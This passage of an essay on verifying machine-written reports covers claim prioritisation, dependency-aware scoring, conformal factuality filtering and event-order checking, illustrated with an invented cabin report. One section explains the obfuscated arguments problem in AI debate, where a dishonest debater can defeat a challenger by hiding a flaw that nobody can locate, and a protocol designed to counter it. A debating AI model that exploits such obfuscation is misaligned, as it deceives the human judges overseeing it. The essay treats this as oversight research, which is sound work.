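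The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the three checks had been independent, they would have caught about 89%, based on their separate catch rates. Repeating the same check later in the process added very little, so a second check is more useful if it uses a different method or source.

Someone who receives only the finished report can't check the work between stages, but can often ask for the notes behind it. A table of extracted figures with their sources is much easier to check than the paragraphs written from it. If there are no notes, the closest substitute is to check the report's raw figures before the percentages, explanations and advice derived from them. These results come from planted numerical errors in financial reports and may not hold for errors of interpretation.

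### An order of work

The value of checking a claim depends on three things: the probability $p$ that it is false, the harm $h$ if it is false and nobody notices, and the time $c$ that the check takes. A simple way to combine them is:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times h}{c}$$

Nobody knows exactly how likely a claim is to be wrong or how much harm the error would do, but rough guesses are enough to rank claims. A claim is more likely to be wrong if it is near an error that the checker has already found, and somewhat more likely if it comes late in the text. The harm is greatest if the conclusion would change were the claim false. The harm is also greater if many other claims depend on it, but the number of dependents can be a misleading guide by itself. A company's founding date may support a dozen statements about its age, while the decision whether to invest depends on a single sentence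 about its debts, so the checker should verify that sentence first.

This suggests the following order:

1. Start from the conclusion and follow the arrows backward, listing every claim whose falsity would change it, including unstated ones. Check first the claims that nothing else in the text supports, such as raw figures, definitions and quoted findings.
2. Check the other claims that have many dependents. They may not affect the main conclusion, but an error in one of them will need correcting in many places.
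3. If there is no dependency graph, give priority to early claims, since later ones are more likely to build on them. The exception is a summary or recommendation at the top of the report, which comes first on the page but last in the argument.
4. Check a random sample of everything else.

When a check finds an error, the checker should pause work on the list and check the claims that depend on the false one, then the claims near it.

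The checker takes a random sample because the ranking may be wrong. If 30 randomly chosen claims all pass, the error rate among the claims left out is probably below 10%, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. If the sample contains an error that changes the conclusion, the dependency graph is missing an arrow, and the checker should redo the first step before continuing.

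In the invented cabin report, the owner would first measure the refrigerator's power draw (C1), because C2, C4 and C6 all depend on it and a draw above 66.7 W would reverse the recommendation. The owner would then look up the inverter's losses, the battery's capacity (C3) and the weather record (C5). Last, the owner would check how warm the report's other advice would keep the cabin.

 That advice, to spend the generator money on insulation, depends on C6 and can't affect it, so it can wait.

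### When no single step looks wrong

This order of work assumes that a checker who looks hard enough at a false claim will see that it is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where this assumption fails, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Everyone may know that a long argument contains an error, but nobody can say which step is wrong.

The problem arose in research on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for judging answers too complex for a person to check directly. One AI system gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second system picks a claim to challenge, the first breaks that claim down further, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. In a dispute over a large piece of software, for example, the person might only have to check which version of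 a library is installed.

This works if the challenger can find the faulty claim. Suppose a debater says that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The argument consists of 1,000 claims, each stating that the number has no factor in a particular range, and together the ranges run from 2 to the number's square root. The number is actually the product of two different large primes, so exactly one claim is false. The challenger can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't require finding its factors. But identifying the false claim means finding a factor, which may be beyond any existing computer, so the challenger can lose despite knowing that the argument is wrong.

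Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't purely theoretical. One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the full argument in a form a person can judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that most of the argument never has to be written or read.

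Their own protocol changes who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, and the steps repeat until a person can judge what remains.

If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

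Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win this game on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly affect whether the conclusion is true.

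The argument about the prime number is unstable. If every claim has a probability of 100%, the number is prime. If each has a probability of 99.9% because exactly one of them is false, the number is not prime. An estimator who can't tell these cases apart has to reject both, so the protocol would reject this argument even if the number were prime. The prover would then need to find just one stable argument instead.

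A checker can apply the idea without running a debate by making several premises slightly worse at once. In the cabin report, the refrigerator's draw, the battery's capacity and the length of the sunless spell could each be off by 10% without changing the recommendation if the other two were exact. But if all three were off by 5% in the unfavorable direction, the battery would last 36.2 hours and the sunless spell would last 37.8, so the recommendation would be wrong even though none of the three figures looked bad.

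The proofs describe an idealized game. For their results to hold in practice, training would have to lead real models to strategies close to the ones in the proofs, and the people who settle the last small disputes would have to judge them correctly, neither of which has been proved. It is also unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments, or whether a model could find them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that experiments with language models as debaters and judges have shown some positive signs, but these used standard datasets and earlier forms of debate.

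An earlier preprint defined the stability condition using conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the corrected version uses the probability of each claim by itself.

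## Scoring a text whose claims depend on one another

Once a checker has a verdict on each claim, the usual last step is to report the percentage that passed. That number is ambiguous when some claims depend on others. Suppose the owner of the invented cabin measures the refrigerator and finds that C1, the claim that it draws 60 W, is false. C3 (the battery's capacity) and C5 (the longest sunless spell) are true. C2, C4 and C6 follow correctly from the claims before them, but all three rest on C1. There are at least three ways to count them:

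| Treatment of C2, C4 and C6 | Score | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, because each inference is valid | 5/6 (83%) | How often did the writer get a fact or an inference right? |
| Fail, because a premise is false | 2/6 (33%) | How much of the report still has support? |
| Left out as uncheckable until someone corrects C1 | 2/3 (67%) | How accurate are the facts that the report starts from? |

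Someone comparing two language models might prefer the score of 5/6, since the model made only one mistake. The cabin's owner needs the score of 2/6, because the recommendation is among the claims that are no longer supported.

Checking programs often produce one of these scores without anyone having chosen it. A program that writes the 60 W into C4 before checking it will pass C4, which moves the score toward 5/6. PARC, the premise-tracing method of Mukherjee and colleagues, does not count a step as correct if it inherits an error, which gives 2/6. A program that looks up each claim separately can produce another score. If the refrigerator draws 65 W, no generator is needed (ignoring conversion losses), so C6 is true and the score is 3/6.

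Whether scoring counts inherited errors can change results a good deal. In *AvalancheBench*, the test with three invented companies, inherited errors caused 28.5% of the lost points. Judging answers only on their own reasoning would have removed those losses.

The 5/6 and 2/6 scores also depend on how much working the report shows. If the cabin report gave only C1, C3, C5 and C6, they would become 3/4 and 2/4. If it instead kept all six claims and added ten figures derived from C1, such as the refrigerator's weekly and yearly consumption, they would become 15/16 and 2/16. The 2/3 would stay the same in both cases. So a model that spells out its reasoning can score much higher or much lower than a terse one that got the same facts wrong, depending on which score is used.

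No percentage shows whether the conclusion is still supported. If C5 were false instead of C1, only C6 would lose its support and the score would rise from 2/6 to 4/6, but the owner would be just as unsure about the generator. Reporting the native errors, the inherited errors and the state of the conclusion separately is more useful. For the cabin, the report would list one native error, three inherited errors, and a recommendation that needs recalculating.

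### Confidence in each claim and in the whole text

Suppose a checker is 95% confident of each of 20 claims. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 claims are true is only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If each of a report's 20 claims has a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95, depending on how the errors are related. Suppose there are 100 such reports and each claim is false in five of them, which makes 100 errors in total. If no two errors fall in the same report, every report contains one. If all the errors fall in the same five reports, the other 95 have none.

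For claims with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the general limits are:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i$$

The probability that at least one claim in the text is wrong is at most the sum of the individual claims' probabilities of being wrong, and at least the largest of them.

Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims tend to come in runs, so the real figure for a machine-written text is probably above 0.36. How far above depends on how strongly the errors cluster, which the 20 confidence levels don't show.

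The checker would have to be 99.75% sure of each claim to be 95% sure of all 20 without knowing how the errors are related. Assuming independence lowers this only to 99.74%, so the relation between errors hardly matters at such high confidence. That confidence is hard to reach. The agent that Huang and colleagues built for research reports judged 83.4% of its test claims correctly.

A dependency graph helps here because a claim that follows with certainty from other claims adds no uncertainty. If the checker is 95% sure of each of the six claims in the cabin report and ignores the dependencies, the probability that all six are true could be as low as 0.70. But C2, C4 and C6 follow from C1, C3 and C5, so the whole report is true whenever those three are, and the probability of that is at least 0.85, however the errors are related. Unstated premises count too, so adding "Conversion losses are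 below 10%", also at 95%, lowers the minimum to 0.80.

### The preface paradox

In philosophy, *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) illustrates this gap between the parts and the whole with an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in the new one is false. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson's real example is a 1952 mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder, who takes the blame in the preface for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

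The reader of a fact-checked report is in the same position. Even if every claim passed, the verifier's past mistakes are good evidence that some are false.

One reply is to give up the rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept the two together. Henry Kyburg argued for this using a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. But accepting all million statements together means accepting that no ticket will win, which is false. On this view, the author can accept each statement in the book without accepting that the book is free of errors.

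The reply creates a problem, because arguments have to combine their premises. C6 needs C1, C3 and C5 together, so a checker who could not combine accepted claims could never reach the recommendation. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, therefore keeps the rule in a restrained form he calls "lossy". People may combine claims, but they have to track how much certainty each combination can lose. The limits above are one way to do this. If three premises are each 95% certain, a conclusion that follows from them is at least 85% certain, but with 20 such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

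Many checking systems treat a claim as certain once it passes some threshold, until someone withdraws it. Makinson describes this simpler method as "quick and dirty". Doyle's truth maintenance system does this with its "in" and "out" labels, and so does any verifier that takes "supported" claims as premises for later ones. This leaves little to track, but a long argument can lose most of its certainty without any label changing.

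### Coherent factuality

Another approach is to set a target for whole texts and delete claims until enough texts meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which treats claims as independent, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to set its confidence threshold so that, for example, 90% of the filtered texts contain no false claim.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues adapted the method to claims that depend on each other. They call their standard coherent factuality, and it applies to a list of claims in a definite order. With $X$ for the question and $C_{\text{true}}$ for the reference knowledge, a list $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is coherently factual if:

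$$\text{for every } i,\quad y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\; X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

If one claim fails this test, the whole list fails. If C1 is false, the six cabin claims are not coherently factual. The longest list the owner can keep is C3 and C5, the same two claims that pass in the 2/6 score.

The definition covers the order of an argument, so a solution has to define a variable before using it. It doesn't cover the order in which events happened, which needs a separate test such as the order term in the DoveScore metric. It also doesn't require relevance, so a list of true but irrelevant remarks would pass, though the models in the experiments always tried to answer the question.

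What counts as reference knowledge depends on the question. A solution can usually assume that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. Outside mathematics, too, people disagree about what follows from what. Even if the refrigerator draws 60 W, an electrician would deny that C4 follows from C2 and C3, because the report doesn't mention conversion losses. Someone who has never heard of an inverter would accept the inference. Whether a text is coherently factual therefore depends on the standards of the people who judge it.

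### Ideal and approximate graphs

Someone who knew everything relevant could draw an ideal deducibility graph. It has one extra point, the starting point, which stands for the question and the reference knowledge together. Arrows lead from the starting point to the claims that follow directly from it, from those to the claims that follow next, and so on. No path leads from the starting point to a false or unsupported claim. With C1 false, the ideal graph for the cabin has arrows from the starting point to C3 and C5, and the other four claims are unconnected. A program could then easily filter the text by keeping the claims the arrows reach and deleting the rest.

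Nobody has such a graph for a new text, since drawing it requires knowing which claims are true. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore use an approximate deducibility graph, which has no starting point and records only which claims rest on which. Call a set of claims complete if it includes everything that its members rest on, directly or through other claims. The approximate graph has to meet two conditions:

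- If a complete set of claims has any coherently factual order, then every order that follows the arrows is coherently factual.
- If a complete set has no coherently factual order, adding more claims to it never produces one.

The first condition requires the arrows to capture enough premises. If the arrow from C2 to C4 were missing, the graph would allow C4 to appear before C2, without support. The second means that if a claim is bad, every larger set that contains it is bad too. Extra arrows are allowed as long as they don't form a cycle, but they can lead the filter to delete a sound claim along with another that it doesn't depend on.

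GPT-4o drew the graphs after being given a few examples with explanations. The team compared ten of them with ideal graphs it had drawn by hand. GPT-4o's graphs needed an average of 1.8 changes to match the ideal ones, and all ten met both conditions. Graphs by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, needed an average of 10.7 changes, and only four of the ten met both conditions.

GPT-4o's graphs also seemed to work better than the hand-drawn ones, probably because GPT-4o also draws arrows between false claims, which an ideal graph doesn't need. If one false claim led to another, the filter can then delete the second along with the first, even when the second looks plausible by itself.

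### Filtering and calibration

The filter first gives each claim a risk score. It has GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counts how many of those answers support the claim, with fewer meaning higher risk. A variant averages the claim's score with the median risk score of the claims derived from it, on the theory that a claim with doubtful consequences is doubtful too.

The program then picks a threshold and does two things:

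1. It keeps only the claims whose risk is at or below the threshold.
2. It goes through the remaining claims in order and drops any whose ancestors (the claims it rests on, directly or indirectly) are gone.

Suppose C1 in the cabin report has a risk of 0.4 and every other claim has 0.2 or less (the scores are invented). With a threshold of 0.3, a filter that treats claims as independent deletes C1 and keeps the rest. The report then begins "So it uses 1.44 kWh a day", and a reader can't tell what "it" is or where the figure comes from. The graph filter also drops C2, C4 and C6, leaving C3 and C5. With a threshold of 0.4, it keeps all six claims.

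The program sets the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of similar texts that people have already judged. For each text, it starts with an empty list, raises the threshold, and notes where the first version with an error appears. It then chooses a threshold that is below that point in $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ of the texts, where $n$ is the number of texts, $\alpha$ is the share of failures the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 texts and a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), that is 46 texts.

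Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove the following about a new text filtered with this threshold:

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the filtered text is coherently factual}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For 50 texts and a 90% target, the probability lies between 90% and 92%.

The lower limit is the actual guarantee. It requires only exchangeability, which means that the new text and the calibration texts come from the same source, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. The guarantee holds even when the graphs are poor. More filtered versions then contain errors, so calibration sets a stricter threshold.

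The upper limit shows that the filter isn't much stricter than necessary. This limit holds only if every graph meets the two conditions above and every unfiltered text contains at least one error.

The safest way to label the calibration texts is for people to judge whole sets of claims, but the number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the length of the text. A quicker way is to ask, for each claim, whether it would be true if its ancestors were. This takes one judgment per claim, but it makes the guarantee depend on the graphs after all, because a missing arrow can lead to a wrong label. In the main experiment, the team calibrated with the quicker labels, tested against the safer ones, and found that both limits still held.

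Very strict targets need more labeled texts. With 50, the highest possible target is about 98%. For 99%, the formula would require a threshold that is safe for 51 of the 50 texts, which is impossible, so the filter could only return an empty output. A 99% target needs at least 99 labeled texts.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over texts like those in the calibration set, not for any particular text or type of question. For example, if a fifth of the texts are hard, a filter could meet a 90% target by getting every easy text right and only half of the hard ones. Someone with a hard question would then have a 50% chance of an error. Calibrating on mathematics solutions also provides no guarantee for reports about cabins.

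An empty text also counts as a success, because it contains no errors. Suppose a filter with a 90% target returns an empty text half of the time. Out of 100 texts, the 50 empty ones all pass, so only 40 of the other 50 need to be correct to meet the target. The success rate among the non-empty texts would then be 80%.

For this reason, a factuality figure means little without the share of claims that the filter kept. On GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, the graph filter reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%.

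Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried three simpler methods:

- Filtering claims independently failed to reach the targets for coherent factuality, because it kept steps whose premises it had deleted.
- Filtering independently and then removing the orphaned steps produced coherent texts, but it deleted more than the target required.
- Assuming that each claim rests on the one before it kept fewer claims at most targets. On a second dataset, made up of reasoning problems in words, this did better, probably because those solutions run in a straighter line.

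With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free texts contained a correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering. The other 36% didn't solve the problem, even though they contained no errors.

The text that the graph filter kept was easier to check, though. For cases where the two filters had produced different texts, the team asked GPT-4o whether each filtered solution contained an error. It wrongly reported an error in 17% of cases with the graph filter and 32% with the independent one. A sound step can easily look like a mistake when its premise is missing. GPT-4o also missed fewer real errors with the graph filter (2% against 5%).

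### Giving the filtered text back to the model

A filtered solution can also serve as a starting point for a new one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model the original question together with the filtered text and asked it to fill in the rest. Without this help, 28% of its answers contained an error. The table shows the error rate after the second attempt:

| Tolerated failures ($\alpha$) | After coherent filtering | After independent filtering |
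|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

At the strictest target, independent filtering hardly helped, while coherent filtering removed nearly two thirds of the errors. The gap narrowed at looser targets. A plausible explanation is that strict independent filtering removes so many steps that the model can no longer follow the rest, whereas coherent filtering leaves a shorter argument that still makes sense.

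For a long report, this suggests that it is better to build on what survives the filter than to publish it as is. A checker could keep the well-supported part, have the model rewrite the rest from there, and then check the new claims. However, the guarantee for the filtered version doesn't extend to the completed text, because that text contains new claims.

### Longer texts and other subjects

The method has had little testing on long prose. The team reported that its graphs for the *FActScore* biographies were meaningless and contained cycles, and that GPT-4o had trouble with longer solutions that contained many claims. Newer models probably draw better graphs, but they may still be unable to draw a usable one for a forty-page report.

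The prompt may partly explain the biography result. The published prompt given to GPT-4o for mathematics and reasoning problems described a claim with no links to any other as unlikely. That suits a worked solution, but most claims in a biography stand alone. If the team used similar wording for the biographies, the model may have invented links. In principle, the filter can assess unconnected claims one by one, as the older method does. A report usually mixes background facts with arguments, so a prompt for reports should allow for both.

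Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, extend the idea to scientific answers and test each statement as the model produces it. Their system uses fixed rules for laws such as the conservation of energy, a language model's judgment, and a comparison of the text with the formulas and images. When a statement fails, the system keeps the statements that have already passed and has the model continue differently from there. This could prevent inherited errors instead of deleting them afterwards.

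The evidence for it is weak. On a set of physics problems, the full system answered 50.1% correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4, and 91.7% of the system's output counted as scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% of GPT-4's. But the paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy as 43.5%, and a version of the system without the dependency graph did better than the full one on both measures (53.1% and 92.1%). The proof that errors can't spread assumes that any statement that passes the checks is true, and a reader would want that assumption tested. The passage on failed biography graphs matches the one by Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word, so it can't count as a second confirmation.

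Two other papers apply conformal filtering to answers that models write from retrieved documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers questions that need several rounds of searching. Its filter scores each claim separately, and stricter targets leave fewer claims or none. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) covers agents that decide what to search for next. Stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims, but a larger share of those answers had every claim supported. The paper therefore recommends reporting both figures together.

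These studies measure whether the remaining claims have support, not whether they still form an argument. Published tests of graph-based filters seem to cover only short solutions and exam-style questions.

Another weakness is that the filter's success depends critically on the risk scores, according to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). The guarantee holds for any scores, but with random ones the filter would have to delete nearly everything to meet its target. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use repetition across several answers, which is a poor sign of truth when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model always assumes that a refrigerator draws 60 W, C1 will get a low risk score and the filter will keep it.

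Someone checking a single report may not want anything deleted. They can use the same filter to mark the claims it would have removed, and the guarantee then covers the unmarked claims, read without the marked ones. In the cabin report, with the invented risk scores and a threshold of 0.3, the owner would see C1 marked as doubtful and C2, C4 and C6 as depending on it, and would know to measure the refrigerator before deciding about the generator.

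## Checking the order of events

A text can tell a false story even when all its claims are true, if it puts events in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In the true account, Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and then Amy went to the movies with John. The false version moves the last event to the front: "Amy went to movies with John. Mike hit Amy. Mike and Amy broke up."

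A reader of the false version will probably conclude that the outing with John provoked the violence, which shifts some of the blame to Amy. No sentence states this implicature; the reader infers it from the order of events. A program that splits both versions into claims gets the same three claims from each, finds all of them true, and gives both a perfect score.

### Order of telling and order of happening

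A checker can't require a text to present events in the order they happened, because a flashback can correctly present them out of order. For example, a flashback could start with the movies and continue, "Weeks earlier, Mike had hit her, and they had broken up." The false version presents the events in the same order, but here "weeks earlier" and "had" show that Mike hit her and they broke up before the movies.

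Ordinary reports also mention events out of order, often within one sentence. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (Eirew, Avisar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an investigation that found food poisoning had caused a sickness. The sentence mentions the investigation first, although it happened last.

To recover the order of happening, a checker has to look for cues in the wording. The annotation rules in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) list several:

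- connectives such as "before", "after" and "then"
- backward-looking words such as "preceded" and "prior to"
- logical necessity, when one event presupposes another
- verbs of speech and memory, since people report or recall an event after it happens

If the only clue is that one sentence comes before the other, annotators have to answer "too hard to tell". This rule is sensible for establishing what happened, but the false story about Amy would pass under it because the story contains no connectives. The story deceives readers because they infer the order of events from the order of sentences. A checker should therefore apply the strict rule to the sources, but read the text under review as an ordinary reader would, assuming that events happened in the order they are told unless the wording indicates otherwise.

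### False stories made of true sentences

To test whether verifiers notice such changes, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie, named after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to give them a new meaning. It has 1,303 source texts, about half of them literary and half transcripts of TV series, each with a correct summary. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

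GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program then shuffled the list to a set degree, measured by inversions, which are pairs of events in the opposite order to the original. A list of $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so:

$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of inverted pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The measure is 0 for the original order and 1 for a complete reversal. In the false story about Amy, the outing comes before both the violence and the breakup, when it should come after them. Two of the three pairs are inverted, so the measure is 0.67.

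Each summary has four false versions:

| Difficulty for the verifier | Share of pairs inverted |
|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% |
| Medium | 55–65% |
| Hard | 30–40% |
| Extreme | 5–15% |

A random shuffle inverts half the pairs of events on average, so the easy versions are nearly in reverse order. In an extreme version with ten events, only three to six of the 45 pairs are inverted.

GPT-4o mini then wrote the false stories. It often failed to keep the shuffled order when given the whole list, so the team gave it one event at a time and told it that each happened after everything already written. The model also rewrote the correct and false summaries in other narrative styles, such as flashback, without changing their meaning.

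Two people checked 200 of the false stories, 50 at each difficulty. At every level, at least 96% had a different meaning from the correct summary, at least 98% kept the events intact, and at least 94% read smoothly. The result for the extreme difficulty is the most useful because it shows that even a little shuffling usually changed the meaning. However, one of the checkers was an author of the paper.

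Scoring an ordering by its share of inverted pairs allows partial credit. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of how models handle long documents, uses a closely related measure, pairwise accuracy, to score how well models put shuffled sections back in order. By contrast, the experts who reviewed the answers in *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark on changing customs rules, accepted an ordering only if all of it matched. Moving the last of ten events to the front leaves 80% of the pairs in the right order, but the ordering gets no credit under the strict standard.

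### What verifiers missed

Zheng and colleagues compared verifiers by AUC, the probability that a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. AUC is given here as a percentage, so guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

FActScore, the original claim-by-claim method, scored 50.45. The best judge of whole texts was GPT-4o mini, which read the source and the summary together and scored 64.23. It would still rate the false story above the true one in more than a third of comparisons.

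Verifiers that checked smaller units of text generally did worse. AlignScore, the best of those that checked separate sentences, scored 56.63. A sentence can contain two events and a word such as "after", so it keeps some of the order that is lost when FActScore splits it further. AlignScore uses a different model from the others, but FActScore also ran on GPT-4o mini, and the gap of almost 14 points between those two methods is good evidence that splitting the text caused much of the drop in score.

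Reading the whole text isn't enough by itself. Judges based on the smallest models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, scored about 50 to 51 because they tended to give high marks to both correct and false summaries.

The team also reports that rewriting a summary as a flashback or in another style hardly changed the scores, which it takes as a sign of robustness. But the judge can barely tell a true order from a false one, so the stable scores may only show that its scoring depends little on order.

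### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which checks claims separately and then compares their order. It has five steps:

1. Split the text into descriptive facts, which have no place in a sequence, and events, which do.
2. Check every fact and event against the source. The share of events that pass is $S_E$, and the share of descriptive facts that pass is $S_D$.
3. Sort the events that passed into the order given by the source, and sort them again into the order given by the text.
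4. Compare the two lists. The order score, $S_{EO}$, is 1 minus the share of inverted pairs.
5. Combine the scores, with $\alpha$ for the share of events among all the facts and events:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha) \cdot S_D$$

In the paper's worked example, the text about Amy also calls her a beautiful girl. This gives one descriptive fact and three events, so $\alpha$ is 3/4. All four are true, so $S_E$ and $S_D$ are both 1. Two of the three pairs of events are inverted, so $S_{EO}$ is 1/3. The result is:

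$$\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 = 0.5$$

Without the order score, the text would get a perfect 1. On the whole benchmark, DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.25, also with GPT-4o mini:

| Verifier | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
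| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| AlignScore, sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| FActScore, small facts | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |

DoveScore was almost 15 points better than FActScore but only about one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text. On the subtlest shuffles, it did worse than the best whole-text judge, Qwen3-32B, and slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. Its main advantage over a whole-text judge that returns only a number is that it produces two lists of events, so a person can see which ones are out of order.

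The sorting is probably part of the problem. The model sorts all the events at once, which takes less computation than comparing them in pairs, and Zheng and colleagues say this step most needs research. If the model sorts the events of a correct story wrongly, the story loses points for an error it doesn't contain.

The formula also gives all inversions the same weight. In a text with ten events, reversing two neighboring ones leaves 44 of the 45 pairs in order, so $S_{EO}$ is still about 0.98, and the effect is even smaller in longer texts with more events. Yet those two events could be a protest and a police action, an example Zheng and colleagues give, and their order may determine whom the reader blames.

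The benchmark has limits. A model wrote the false stories, so they may differ in style from misleading texts written by people. The false stories are all in English and retell fiction. The language models used as whole-text judges date from 2024 and 2025.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have been tested on similar tasks, though apparently not on MontageLie itself. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of Chinese and English fiction. The passages run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.81% of the errors in numbers but only 36.25% of the errors in the order of events. Errors of order and errors of cause were generally the hardest for every model tested.

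A model got credit only if its explanation pointed to the right error. GPT-5.2-chat was much better at judging whether a summary contained any error, with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 81% depending on length. A summary could contain several errors, so a model could reject it because of a wrong name without noticing the wrong order, and correcting only the name would leave the summary misleading.

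Eirew and colleagues had more encouraging results. They collected 6,079 disaster reports from ReliefWeb, a United Nations site. GPT-5.2 used similar reports to generate timelines, such as a storm followed by flooding, displacement and aid. The team reviewed the timelines and removed the poor ones. The model then had to decide which reports described a timeline's events in a compatible order. It extracted a timeline from each report, looked for evidence of each event, then compared the orders.

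To test whether the model was sensitive to order, the team altered 25 of the timelines, for example by moving one event, and had the model judge 70 matching reports again. It reversed its verdict in 86% of cases. Most of the rest involved an unclear order, which it was instructed to accept. Two authors also judged 50 pairs of timelines and reports, half of which the model had rejected only because of the order. Each agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

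The two studies are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that shorter texts and more specific instructions help. The disaster reports averaged 500 words, while the fiction was many times longer. GPT-5.2 was also explicitly told to build a timeline and compare it, whereas the models in LongNovel had to look for any kind of error.

A second experiment by Eirew and colleagues supports comparing the orders explicitly. Their program searched for reports that fit a timeline by matching each event to a sentence. One version allowed matches in any order, and the other required them to follow the timeline. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct report, if it was in the top ten. Requiring the right order raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.70 with one matching model and from 0.46 to 0.65 with another. Instructing small search models to account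 for order brought no consistent gain.

GPT-5.2 supplied both the correct answers and the chronological sorting of sentences, which could have favored this method. But leaving the sentences in their original order gave nearly the same score (0.67, compared with 0.70 when sorted), so the sorting explains little of the gain. The similar scores also show that these reports mostly describe events in the order they happened. Sorting would probably matter more for news articles, which often open with the latest development.

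### Comparing two timelines

These results favor making the comparison in stages, with a person or a strong model inspecting the differences:

1. **Extract the events.** Record each event with its date, if there is one, and the words that indicate its order. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that turns medical notes into patient histories, also labels how certain each date is, which stops a guess from becoming a fact. Events can overlap as well, so *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark on legal cases, distinguishes an event that happens during another from one that happens after it.
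2. **Look for contradictions within the text.** The instructions in *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of errors in machine-written fiction, have a model look for impossible dates, durations and simultaneous events. One example is a day that is a scorching July afternoon in one paragraph and snowy three paragraphs later. This step needs no outside source.
3. **Build a timeline from the text and another from the sources.** Build the second without looking at the first, and leave events unordered where the sources don't settle the matter.
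4. **List the inversions and inspect each one for a changed cause.** Ask what a reader would conclude from each order, and whether the difference affects blame, credit or the text's conclusion. Many inversions are harmless, just as some steps in a set of instructions can be exchanged.

Suppose the invented cabin report also describes last winter, and the owner compares it with a dated log:

| | Owner's log | Invented report |
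|---|---|---|
| 1 | The power failed | The owner installed the present battery |
| 2 | The owner swept snow off the panels | The power failed |
| 3 | The owner installed the present battery | The owner swept snow off the panels |
| 4 | An electrician inspected the wiring | The owner replaced the porch light |
| 5 | The owner replaced the porch light | An electrician inspected the wiring |

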